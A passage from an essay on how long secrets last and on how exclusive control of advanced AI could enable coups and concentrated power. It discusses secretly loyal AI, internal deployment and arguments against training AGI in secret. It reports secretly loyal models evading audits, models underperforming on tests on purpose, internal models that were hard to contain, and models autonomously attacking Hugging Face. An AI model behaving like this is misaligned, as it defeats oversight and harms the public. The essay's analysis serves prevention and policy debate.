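If all 40,000 employees knew the secret, Grimes's low leak chance gives a 91 per cent probability of exposure within 16 years, so Biopreparat's secret lasted somewhat longer than expected. If only the 9,000 scientists and engineers knew, the probability is 44 per cent, and 16 years of secrecy is unsurprising. At the high leak chance, even 9,000 insiders would have had less than one chance in a million of keeping the secret that long, and Bletchley Park's silence would have been even less likely. The FBI laboratory's leak rate is therefore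 a bad guide to organisations that take secrecy seriously.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, found that Soviet officials classified the germ programme more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal under international law. They also restricted information about it so tightly that even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the leadership made its decisions. Soviet scientists had no free press and could seldom travel abroad, so a company in a democracy would probably find it harder to keep such a secret.

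Western governments did have suspicions. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). But outsiders could learn little from the outbreak about the size of the programme.

Britain and the United States did not make the secret public after Pasechnik defected either. In May 1990 their ambassadors protested privately in Moscow. Soviet officials then wrote notes for their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to use with his American counterpart. The notes, which Hoffman published, included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government, without success, to close the programme.

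Soviet officials also misled one another. Hoffman describes a May 1990 memo that gave Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a very selective account of the programme, and says it is unclear what part Gorbachev had played before then. But Leitenberg argues that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal and still denied that it existed.

Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, officially admitted to the programme in April 1992, about 19 years after Biopreparat was founded. As late as January 1993, The Spectator (1993) wrote that the British press had never before printed Pasechnik's name. For more than two years, then, a few governments knew about the programme, but most of their citizens and most Soviet citizens knew nothing about it.

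The full story may still not be known. In 2014 Leitenberg noted that three Russian military laboratories remained closed to foreign inspectors. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a book in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas leave open whether Russia still has parts of an offensive programme. Biopreparat, like Grimes's three scandals, is also a secret that came out. It shows that tens of thousands of people can work on an illegal programme for 16 years before a senior insider exposes it, but not how often that happens.

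### The people who talk

Grimes treats every insider as equally likely to leak. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied who leaks. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They collected 58 pieces of information about each case from interviews, news reports and academic research. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and almost three quarters took place in the United States.

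At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive. Many had other motives too, including a grudge in at least a third of cases and the hope of money in 27 per cent. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case because people tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, but motives are still hard to judge from published sources.

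Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have, which puts the rate between 57 and 67 per cent. Between 20 and 30 per cent unfairly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats. Before they spoke, at least 43 per cent had worried about retaliation, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This doesn't fit Grimes's assumption that an insider is as likely to leak in the twentieth year as in the first. A secret seems most likely to leak soon after someone new learns it. An organisation that keeps hiring therefore keeps taking that risk, while a small, stable group whose members have all decided to stay silent may be less likely to leak than the formula suggests.

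In four fifths of the cases the wrongdoing was continuous, not a single event. For 19 of these, Beri and Baker could establish when the wrongdoing ended, and its median length was about three years. The mean was about seven years because a few cases lasted much longer, including one of 26 years and one of 38. The sample includes only cases in which a whistleblower eventually succeeded, so the median does not show that wrongdoing usually comes to light within three years.

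Beri and Baker acknowledge this, along with the sample's small size and bias towards famous cases. For example, only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, but people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. The sample also can't show how many colleagues knew the same facts and said nothing, which one would need to know to estimate p.

### Leaks that nobody acted on

Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first complained inside their own organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went to someone outside it. Between 1992 and 1997 Frederic Whitehurst, a supervisory agent at the FBI laboratory, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unscientific methods there, and they ignored them. Hagen reports that Whitehurst lost his job after taking the matter to the Justice Department, and that his critics attacked his credibility.

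According to Grimes, the scandal became public in 1998. A later government review found that at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Grimes writes that many innocent men had spent decades in prison, and that several had died there or been executed.

Grimes dates the start of this case to 1992 because Whitehurst's letters prove that FBI managers knew about the problem by then. He counts the next six years as successful secrecy, although an insider was complaining during them. His estimate for the laboratory therefore measures how long a complaint took to have an effect, rather than the time before anyone complained.

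Insiders had also spoken about the NSA's surveillance years before Snowden did. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said that his employer was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised concerns. Drake went to Congress, then to a reporter when that failed, and the government prosecuted him. Hagen argues that because Snowden brought proof, he succeeded where they had failed. Similarly, critics of the Tuskegee study sent an editorial to two leading newspapers and got no response.

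Some of Hagen's other examples are weaker, such as the alleged confessions to a part in President Kennedy's assassination. Most people have rejected these confessions, which may be false. If they are, rejecting them was not a failure to uncover a secret.

Hagen concludes that Grimes was wrong to assume that any leak is enough to expose a secret. A defender could answer that p counts only the leaks that end a secret, so failed leaks are already part of the reason it is so low. The formula then still holds, but p depends on the people who hear a leak as well as on the insiders. An organisation can lower p by keeping documents from its staff, so that anyone who talks has no proof, even if the staff are no more loyal.

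A secret may also come out too late to matter. Hagen credits the philosopher David Coady with the point that many plots need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. The wartime atomic bomb project, for example, stayed secret long enough for the United States to build and use the bomb.

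## How sole control of a technology could become power over a society

The leaders of the wartime bomb project answered to an elected president. People who fear advanced technology in a few hands have something worse in mind, a group that answers to nobody. Their argument has four premises:

1. The technology gives its holder capabilities that outweigh everyone else's.
2. The holder needs few willing helpers.
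3. Other people learn of the technology too late, or cannot respond.
4. The holder wants to use it to gain power, or comes to want to.

If all four conditions are true, a small group could impose its decisions on a society that had no way to reverse them. Most of the organisations described so far met only one or two of them. The National Reconnaissance Office hid its spy satellites for years, but nobody could govern a country with them. Biopreparat made weapons that could have killed huge numbers of people, but it needed tens of thousands of staff and took orders from leaders who already ruled the country.

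Secrecy most strongly supports the premise that other people find out too late. It also reduces the need for willing helpers, because people who don't know what they are working on have no reason to refuse. It can protect a lead in capabilities by giving rivals no reason to hurry. It probably has less effect on motives, although an opportunity is more tempting when nobody would notice someone taking it.

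### Why seizing power takes many people

A coup is an abrupt and illegal seizure of a government, usually by soldiers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers rarely want to fight their comrades, so each tries to end up on the winning side. A soldier who hates the government will still defend it if he expects the others to arrest anyone who rebels, so the plotters' main task is to change what soldiers expect of one another.

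Coup plotters often start by taking over a radio station. They announce that the government has fallen and that the generals support them, and they occupy a few important buildings to make this believable. If nobody contradicts them, the silence seems to confirm the claim. Some plotters gather the senior officers in a room and tell them that everyone present has already agreed to support the coup. Each officer sees no one object and concludes that it must be true.

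A very small force can therefore carry out a successful coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But the 10 soldiers succeeded because thousands of others did not intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Some governments make coups harder by dividing armed force among several rival bodies.

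An elected leader can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and legislature with supporters and changing the law until no one can overrule them. Davidson calls this an executive coup and considers Venezuela the clearest example. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups. The leader needs judges to approve the changes, officials to carry them out and police to enforce them, and any of these people may refuse. To keep their support, the leader usually has to offer a cause they can believe in, which rules out the most blatant abuses.

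After taking control, rulers still need other people to collect taxes, run power stations and guard the palace. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he points out that even a dictator has to share some power to reduce the risk of a revolt.

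### What AI could change

In an April 2025 report, the research institute Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all these people. The report is about AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed at the time. Davidson said that year that AI was much better at coding than at controlling robots.

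Large undertakings currently need many workers. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that it takes 1.5 million people just to run Amazon. Those people have to think their work is at least acceptable. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, a clerk may leak an order, and railway workers may strike. If machines did all these jobs and obeyed one person, nobody would be left to refuse.

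Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one leader and no higher rule limits its obedience. A leader could ask for this without seeming to plan a coup. The American president is already commander-in-chief of the armed forces, and existing weapons do not check whether an order is lawful before they fire. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, especially in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires. In one of Forethought's examples, the army rushes to buy robot soldiers because war seems close. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but give no clear rule for when the two conflict.

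An AI system with a secret loyalty appears neutral but is disposed to serve a particular person or group. Forethought thinks such a loyalty would most likely serve an executive of a leading AI company, who controls how its models are made, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also try to create one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testers mostly missed such loyalties and did only somewhat better when they knew whom a model served.

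The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a small group has sole use of a capability that others cannot soon match. One organisation could pull ahead of the rest, or a few people inside it could shut out their colleagues. For example, a company might restrict a dangerous model to protect the public while its chief executive insists on using it without limits or monitoring. Researchers now need access to the best models to do their jobs, but if AI took over the research, a company could dismiss them and leave only its senior leaders with access.

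Exclusive access to AI, openly obedient AI and secretly loyal AI each make the others easier to achieve. A president with sole use of a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get obedient robots past the legislature. A chief executive whose AI staff openly obey every order could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal. A secretly loyal model could do its best work only for its master, so that no one else had access to its full abilities.

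### A path from a laboratory to the White House

Forethought illustrates the argument with a fictional story set in 2030. The US government merges all leading AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, to protect national security. It gives the programme's director, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The country no longer has an independent laboratory that could match the project or check its work.

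The project then develops an AI system that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He no longer has to persuade dozens of teams to do what he wants, and few people are left who could object or call a journalist.

Reeves starts to worry that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside experts test the systems rigorously but fail to detect the loyalty, because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs.

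The armed forces soon rely on drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The generals cannot override his orders to the machines.

Reeves initially wants to stop other people from misusing a dangerous technology, which he already has the means to do. He doesn't set out to become a dictator. He also never has to tell another person what he is planning. Unlike the 10 soldiers in Ghana, who needed the rest of the army to stand aside, he needs only machines that he already controls.

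The story makes the plan look easier than it would be, because every step in it succeeds. Davidson told AXRP that several steps might fail. A real army would use hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, not copies of one model, and it might be very hard for one person to secretly control them all. Military contractors would review the designs, and the armed forces already look for sabotage by foreign spies. Someone might also keep an old copy of a model and discover its secret loyalty five years later with a better test. A plotter would have to take these risks without knowing whether the plan could work.

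Forethought describes other routes that avoid some of these problems. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take over military robots that were not loyal to it. A company with automated factories might secretly build its own force of small drones. An elected leader might demand robots that obey the head of state. Davidson regards this last route as technically much easier because nothing has to stay hidden.

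### How likely Davidson thinks it is

Forethought's report gives no figure for the risk. When Daniel Filan asked Davidson on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson guessed about 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superhuman AI and that their chief executives would face few effective checks. He put the chance that someone powerful would then decide to do something outrageous at roughly 40 per cent, and the chance that the plan would then work at roughly the same.

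Two chances of 40 per cent multiply to 16 per cent, so a total of 10 per cent implies a joint probability of about 60 per cent for everything else the plot needs. Davidson added that the total should perhaps be higher, because either a company or the government could stage a coup. The total is very sensitive to the two guesses. It would fall to about 2.5 per cent if each were 20 per cent, and rise to about 22 per cent if each were 60 per cent.

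Davidson gave the same estimate of about 10 per cent to The Cognitive Revolution, this time for the next 30 years. He thought the risk would be around 2 per cent if existing political trends continued without AI. Asked about the next five years, he said there was some risk but gave no figure. These are one well-informed researcher's estimates, and they can't be checked against past cases because nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup.

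Others have reached similar conclusions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that very fast AI progress could severely erode checks on power. The paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also Davidson. A takeover scenario published by the AI Futures Project draws heavily on Forethought's report. These sources are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests.

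### The American atomic monopoly

From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No state had ever had such an advantage in destructive power, yet the United States did not come to rule the world and could not even get its way in Europe. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on the countries its army had occupied, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and their allies supplied the city by air for almost a year.

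The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, but only about 50 of them in the middle of 1948. They could destroy cities, but occupying and policing the Soviet Union afterwards would have taken millions of soldiers. Those soldiers and their families could vote, and most of them wanted the soldiers to stay at home. The bomb also did not surprise Soviet leaders, whose spies had reported on the project for years, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that such a bomb would work.

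American leaders might not have wanted to rule the world even if they could have, but we can't tell from this case, because they lacked the means. Davidson doubts that a United States with a big lead in AI would dominate other countries if it stayed a democracy, because many powerful Americans believe in trade and alliances, and American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. He thinks an American dictator could override both.

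People who think AI is different have two replies. One is that AI could supply the labour that the bomb did not. A state with enough robots and AI officials could patrol streets, run ministries and keep factories open in a country whose people hated it. This would require machines that could do all those jobs.

The other reply is that AI might extend the lead of whoever controls it. Unlike a bomb, AI already does some of the research that produces better versions of itself. If it did nearly all of that research, progress might speed up so much that years of advances would take months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues assess this prospect using r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each advance adds enough AI labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next, and slows if r is below 1.

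Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on limited historical data. They calculate that if r stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A rival three months behind would then lack two and a half years' worth of advances at today's pace. The Soviet Union had four years to catch up with a technology that was changing much more slowly.

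The need for experiments might well be another obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Researchers test their ideas on large numbers of chips, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. They found no data good enough to show whether experiments do have to grow in this way.

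### Close rivals

If several companies have AI of about the same quality, none of them has much more power than the others. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, so any company would start very far from dominating a large country. Davidson thinks even two independent companies would remove much of the danger, since each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties.

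Forethought expects the number of leading companies to shrink. It cites a forecast that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, a sum few organisations can afford. A government might also merge the companies, as in the story about Reeves. The first company to automate its research might gain a large lead over the rest, although 80,000 Hours points out that competitors could automate their own soon afterwards.

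A company's rivals may also misjudge its lead if it hasn't released its best models. Competition between companies is a better defence against an ambitious chief executive than against an ambitious head of state, because it gives little protection against a government with authority over all of them. A president could order every AI company in the country to supply systems without safeguards, and Davidson thinks a handful of companies might be in a weak position to refuse.

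### Factories, soldiers and electricity

AI needs chips, data centres and a great deal of electricity, and most AI companies buy these from others. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. A chief executive who attacked the government would still need deliveries from Taiwan and power from the grid, and the police could shut down the data centre.

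However, many of these suppliers could help without knowing it. A factory worker who thinks a chip will run a chatbot has no reason to stop making it. The bomb project relied on many workers who did not know what they were building. Dependence on suppliers protects a society only if the suppliers or the authorities discover the plot while they can still stop it. This protection is weaker when the plotter is a head of government, who can already give orders to the army and the police.

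A plotter might also need to control only some of the military's AI systems. Davidson suggests that if 10 per cent of them were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent could win. A small coup can succeed in the same way when most soldiers stand aside. But if humans still made up most of the army, they might not stand aside, because soldiers who would accept a new general may not accept a company's drones.

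Keeping power would take far more labour than seizing it. Somebody would have to repair the grid, grow food, mine metals and make new chips, and a general strike would threaten any ruler whose machines could not do these things. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it acknowledges that building robots able to match people at every task would take significant technological progress. AI will probably reduce the number of helpers a ruler needs long before it reduces that number to zero. A coup in that period could still succeed, but the new rulers would have to bargain with their workers, as past dictators have.

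### Finding out in time

Nobody can quietly build a private army today, because it would take many people and a long time, and the authorities would notice. Davidson agrees that a company that told its staff about a planned coup and asked them to keep quiet would soon be in trouble. On this view, one honest employee is enough to expose the plan in time.

This protection weakens as the number of employees falls. Small groups can keep secrets for a long time, and in the story about Reeves, one man works alone with his machines. Insiders could also hide how capable their AI is. Forethought suggests that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. Even so, a plotter would have to get through the years before AI could do all the work, when many people could still notice something odd.

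Other people may know exactly what is happening and still be unable to stop it. In the executive coup that Davidson describes, the leader does everything in public and claims a legal reason for each step, and opponents lose one fight after another. Hadshar, quoted by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries "to work at human speeds" would still work against vast numbers of fast AI workers. A court may take a year to decide whether an order is legal, and by then AI officials might have carried out thousands more like it.

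Power might become concentrated without a coup. Governments have practical as well as moral reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people do more work and pay more tax. 80,000 Hours argues that this incentive would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments become less accountable when their revenue comes from natural resources rather than taxes on citizens. Elections would continue, but politicians would have less reason to care about the results than about what a few companies wanted.

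This change would probably take years, and people who lost their jobs would notice while they could still vote, so it seems easier to resist than a sudden coup. It also would not depend on secrecy, which matters most to plotters who have no official authority. A chief executive whose plan was discovered early would probably go to prison, but an elected president might announce much the same plan and defend it publicly.

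### Motives and the law

The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that the head of a large AI company is hungry for power, and leaves readers to judge how doubtful that is. There are good reasons to doubt it. People who run these companies are already rich and influential, and they would lose everything in a failed coup. Filan added that someone who had built an AI system that hid its true loyalty from everyone else would have to wonder whether it was also deceiving its master. He thought that even a one-in-20 chance of handing the world to a rogue machine should deter someone with a comfortable life.

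Davidson was only partly convinced. He agreed that executives worried about deceptive AI would hesitate to spread it through the armed forces, and that this would make a coup harder. But he expects companies to sell their models widely because they have persuaded themselves that the models are safe. An executive who has accepted that risk for profit might also accept it for power.

Forethought expects that many people who would never plan a coup might still attempt one if they found that they could succeed. They could get there by small steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. Davidson thinks that chief executives naturally want a little more influence, and gives the example of Elon Musk, who he says altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk liked. But influencing what a chatbot tells people is very far from overthrowing a government, and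 most people who enjoy influence never attempt a coup.

Sole control of a technology could lead to a coup even if most leaders would not want one. Suppose that ten people in succession had the power to carry out a coup, and that each independently had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of wanting to. The chance that at least one would want to is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Trusting the current leaders is therefore not enough, because they will retire or lose their jobs, and people who want power will try hard to replace them.

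Coups are already illegal, but laws against them work only if people enforce them. Davidson notes that a president could not expect American soldiers to help in a coup, in large part because they are loyal to the Constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law. He thinks robots obeying only the president would go against the clear intention of the Constitution. But its framers never imagined a robot army, and he is not confident that a court reading the text line by line would find such an army illegal.

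The law may be more useful before an army has robot soldiers than after. Legislators have to fund the robots, and they can refuse unless the robots are designed to reject unlawful orders. Officers can insist that no single person controls too many robots. Forethought argues that even powerful people have a reason to support such rules, since none of them can be sure who would end up in charge after a coup. But a president who says that war is close may persuade legislators to buy the robots first and settle the rules later.

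## AI companies and the models they use only inside

Leading AI companies are the clearest current example of both worries about secrecy. They are famous and sell their products to huge numbers of people, but their staff work with better models that nobody else can use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

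Everyone in the industry knows that companies have unreleased models, so in Pozen's terms these are a shallow secret. Outsiders know much less about how good the models are, which employees may use them, and what for.

An internal model may also behave differently from the version on sale. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but their researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse. Some employees may be able to write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request, and could tell the model to put their interests first. Stix and colleagues mention a related case from early 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok 3 reportedly had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok was open to the public, which they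 would not have had with a model that only xAI's staff used.

Stix and colleagues describe what could happen. They found no public evidence on whether companies supervise their internal models less strictly than their public ones.

### Why companies keep models inside

Releasing a model takes a lot of work. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists some of it: building filters to catch dangerous requests, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies, meeting lawyers' requirements, and training the model for tasks that customers want done, such as designing slides, but that don't help the company's own research. Testing also takes time. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, which imitates human voices, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024,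 a delay that Stix and colleagues praise as cautious.

Companies also have more selfish reasons to keep a model to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that can do some of their work is worth more to a company if its rivals cannot use it. In September 2026 the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, wrote that the model Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. According to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Astra raised the team's productivity so much that the team brought some of its plans forward by six months. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of time from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) for every human working day. These are the company's own figures, and they show how much AI the researchers used rather than how much faster they made discoveries.

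Competition pushes AI companies to release their models. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months, but that companies have since tended to release models soon after training and testing them, because any company that held back a leading model would lose ground to its rivals. They expect this pressure to ease if one company gets well ahead of the others.

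Patel thinks the gap between companies' internal and public models will grow. If AI progress speeds up, a three-month lead will mean a much larger difference in capability than it does today. Releases may also become unpopular as each new model threatens another group of workers, and the income from selling current models will look small compared with the gains from being first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A company that stopped selling its best models would need someone else to pay for its chips, but investors have already backed Safe Superintelligence, which says that superintelligence will be its first and only product. Outsiders may therefore never see the models it builds before then.

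### How power could grow unseen

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which these incentives lead a company to withhold from sale a model that can do much of its researchers' work, and use it to build a better one. The company does the same with each new model, which could set off an intelligence explosion in private.

They illustrate the effect with a rough calculation, based on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a task needs a third of the computing power it needed a year earlier. After t years, efficiency has grown by a factor of 3^t. If AI researchers raise this to 9^t, the company makes a normal year's progress when 9^t = 3, which gives t = 0.5, or six months.

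Stix and colleagues describe a ninefold gain in efficiency in one year as tripling the rate of progress. But efficiency normally triples each year, so a ninefold gain is two years' progress, and the rate has only doubled. If the rate tripled, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. Both figures cover only the first acceleration, since each new model might speed up the research again.

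Outsiders might see none of this. People usually judge AI progress by trying the latest products, and governments can watch for new data centres and large chip orders. A company that improved its AI purely through better software, and used the result only internally, would give neither signal. Its staff could still tell outsiders, and it might need more chips for its experiments than Stix and colleagues assume.

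The company could then turn its lead into power. It could run huge numbers of AI workers without breaks and outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry it entered. A government might also come to rely on the company's AI for strategic advice, which would give the company political influence that nobody had planned.

In the most worrying version, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model. They may start with harmless personal uses and gradually move towards manipulating people and overthrowing the government by the routes described earlier. They would leave fewer records than an ordinary corrupt executive, who has to work through other people. Stix and colleagues present this as hypothetical and do not estimate how likely it is.

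### What outsiders knew in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published Mills's report that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models than they had released. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said recent advances had shocked researchers, and the companies were struggling to make the new models safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain. Some employees thought the companies should use their future frontier models only internally and never release them. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

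Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and employees worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical. But other evidence supports the central claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems.

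Outsiders learned about some unreleased models through a cyberattack. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company's internal models can therefore harm outsiders who don't know the models exist.

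Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of its models. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Six days later, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly disclosed a delay to training. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed that its unreleased models were far more powerful.

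Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to keep up with AI's abilities. He also admitted an obvious limit of Anthropic's long public reports on its models: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Such reports are useful, but readers can't tell from them what the company has left out.

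Patel strongly objects to companies using a model internally when they consider it too dangerous to release. Patel argues that if a company's safeguards cannot stop a stranger from getting the model's help with a biological weapon, they certainly cannot be trusted while the model builds its own successor. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days first.

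This argument is convincing for models that might deceive their makers, which are at least as dangerous inside the laboratory as outside it. It is weaker when the danger comes from users. A company can vet a few hundred researchers but not every customer, so a model could be safe enough for the researchers and still too risky to sell. But then a small, carefully chosen group has sole use of a powerful technology, which is what people who worry about concentrated power want to avoid.

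Nobody has shown that an AI company has seized political power or tried to. Some of the conditions for doing so were missing in late 2026. Mills's sources said that internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. At least two companies had very strong unreleased models, so neither had a clear monopoly. Both still employed many people who could object, and some employees had evidently talked to a reporter.

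### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, made the best-known case against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He expects the first company to build AGI to hide it for months while using it to build something even more capable, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, rivals racing to catch up, and being shut down.

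Kokotajlo calls this unsafe because very few people would check the system. Only a few dozen specialists might be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because nobody has laws like those of physics for predicting what goals a trained AI system will have. He thinks the most likely result is an AI system that has the wrong goals but that its makers believe is safe.

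He calls it unethical because the same few people would have unprecedented power even if the AI did exactly what they wanted. They could tell it to help them take over the government, or they might abuse it in smaller ways. The company's lawyers would want the AI's help with lawsuits, and its security staff would want help finding which employees were leaking. Leaders who feared a trial for their earlier recklessness might ask the AI how to avoid one. All this could happen even if they had planned none of it when they decided to keep the project secret.

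Kokotajlo also argues that company leaders would gain by telling the president about the project. If the White House knew nothing and an employee reported the project, the president might be alarmed and shut it down. If the leaders had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that they needed his help to keep it from China, he would be likely to see the employee as a traitor. He could help the company find and discredit leakers, and other parts of the government would struggle to stop the project against his wishes. The president would probably not understand the technical arguments about safety, and he would hesitate to consult many experts because each might leak.

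Telling more people usually makes a secret shallower, and an elected president has more right to make such decisions than a chief executive. But Kokotajlo argues that a president who shares the secret also has a reason to protect it. The atomic bomb project worked much like this, with the president's support and without most of Congress knowing. However, the president used that project to fight a war, not to escape democratic control. Involving the head of government makes abuse easier to hide, but does not make it inevitable.

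### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would be harmful. He thought that if a company announced a breakthrough, its rivals would race harder, and the winner would probably be whoever took the most risks with safety or was most willing to use AGI to seize power. In his view, the best hope was for responsible people to build AGI first.

He now thinks that companies will race roughly as hard as they can, whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, as Stalin did when he knew more about the atomic bomb project than Congress. Secrecy would then mainly keep the American public uninformed. He no longer trusts even responsible people with so much power, since they too would be tempted to abuse it.

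Kokotajlo used to think of openness as a choice between hiding everything and publishing everything, including the model weights. His compromise is for companies to tell the public what their best systems can do while keeping the weights secret. Once its models reached a certain score on standard tests, a company would publish its internal results. It would let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model it used itself, while monitoring them for misuse. It would also publish its reasons for believing that the work was safe, and let employees criticise those reasons without asking permission. Kokotajlo said he was less sure of these proposals than of the argument behind them.

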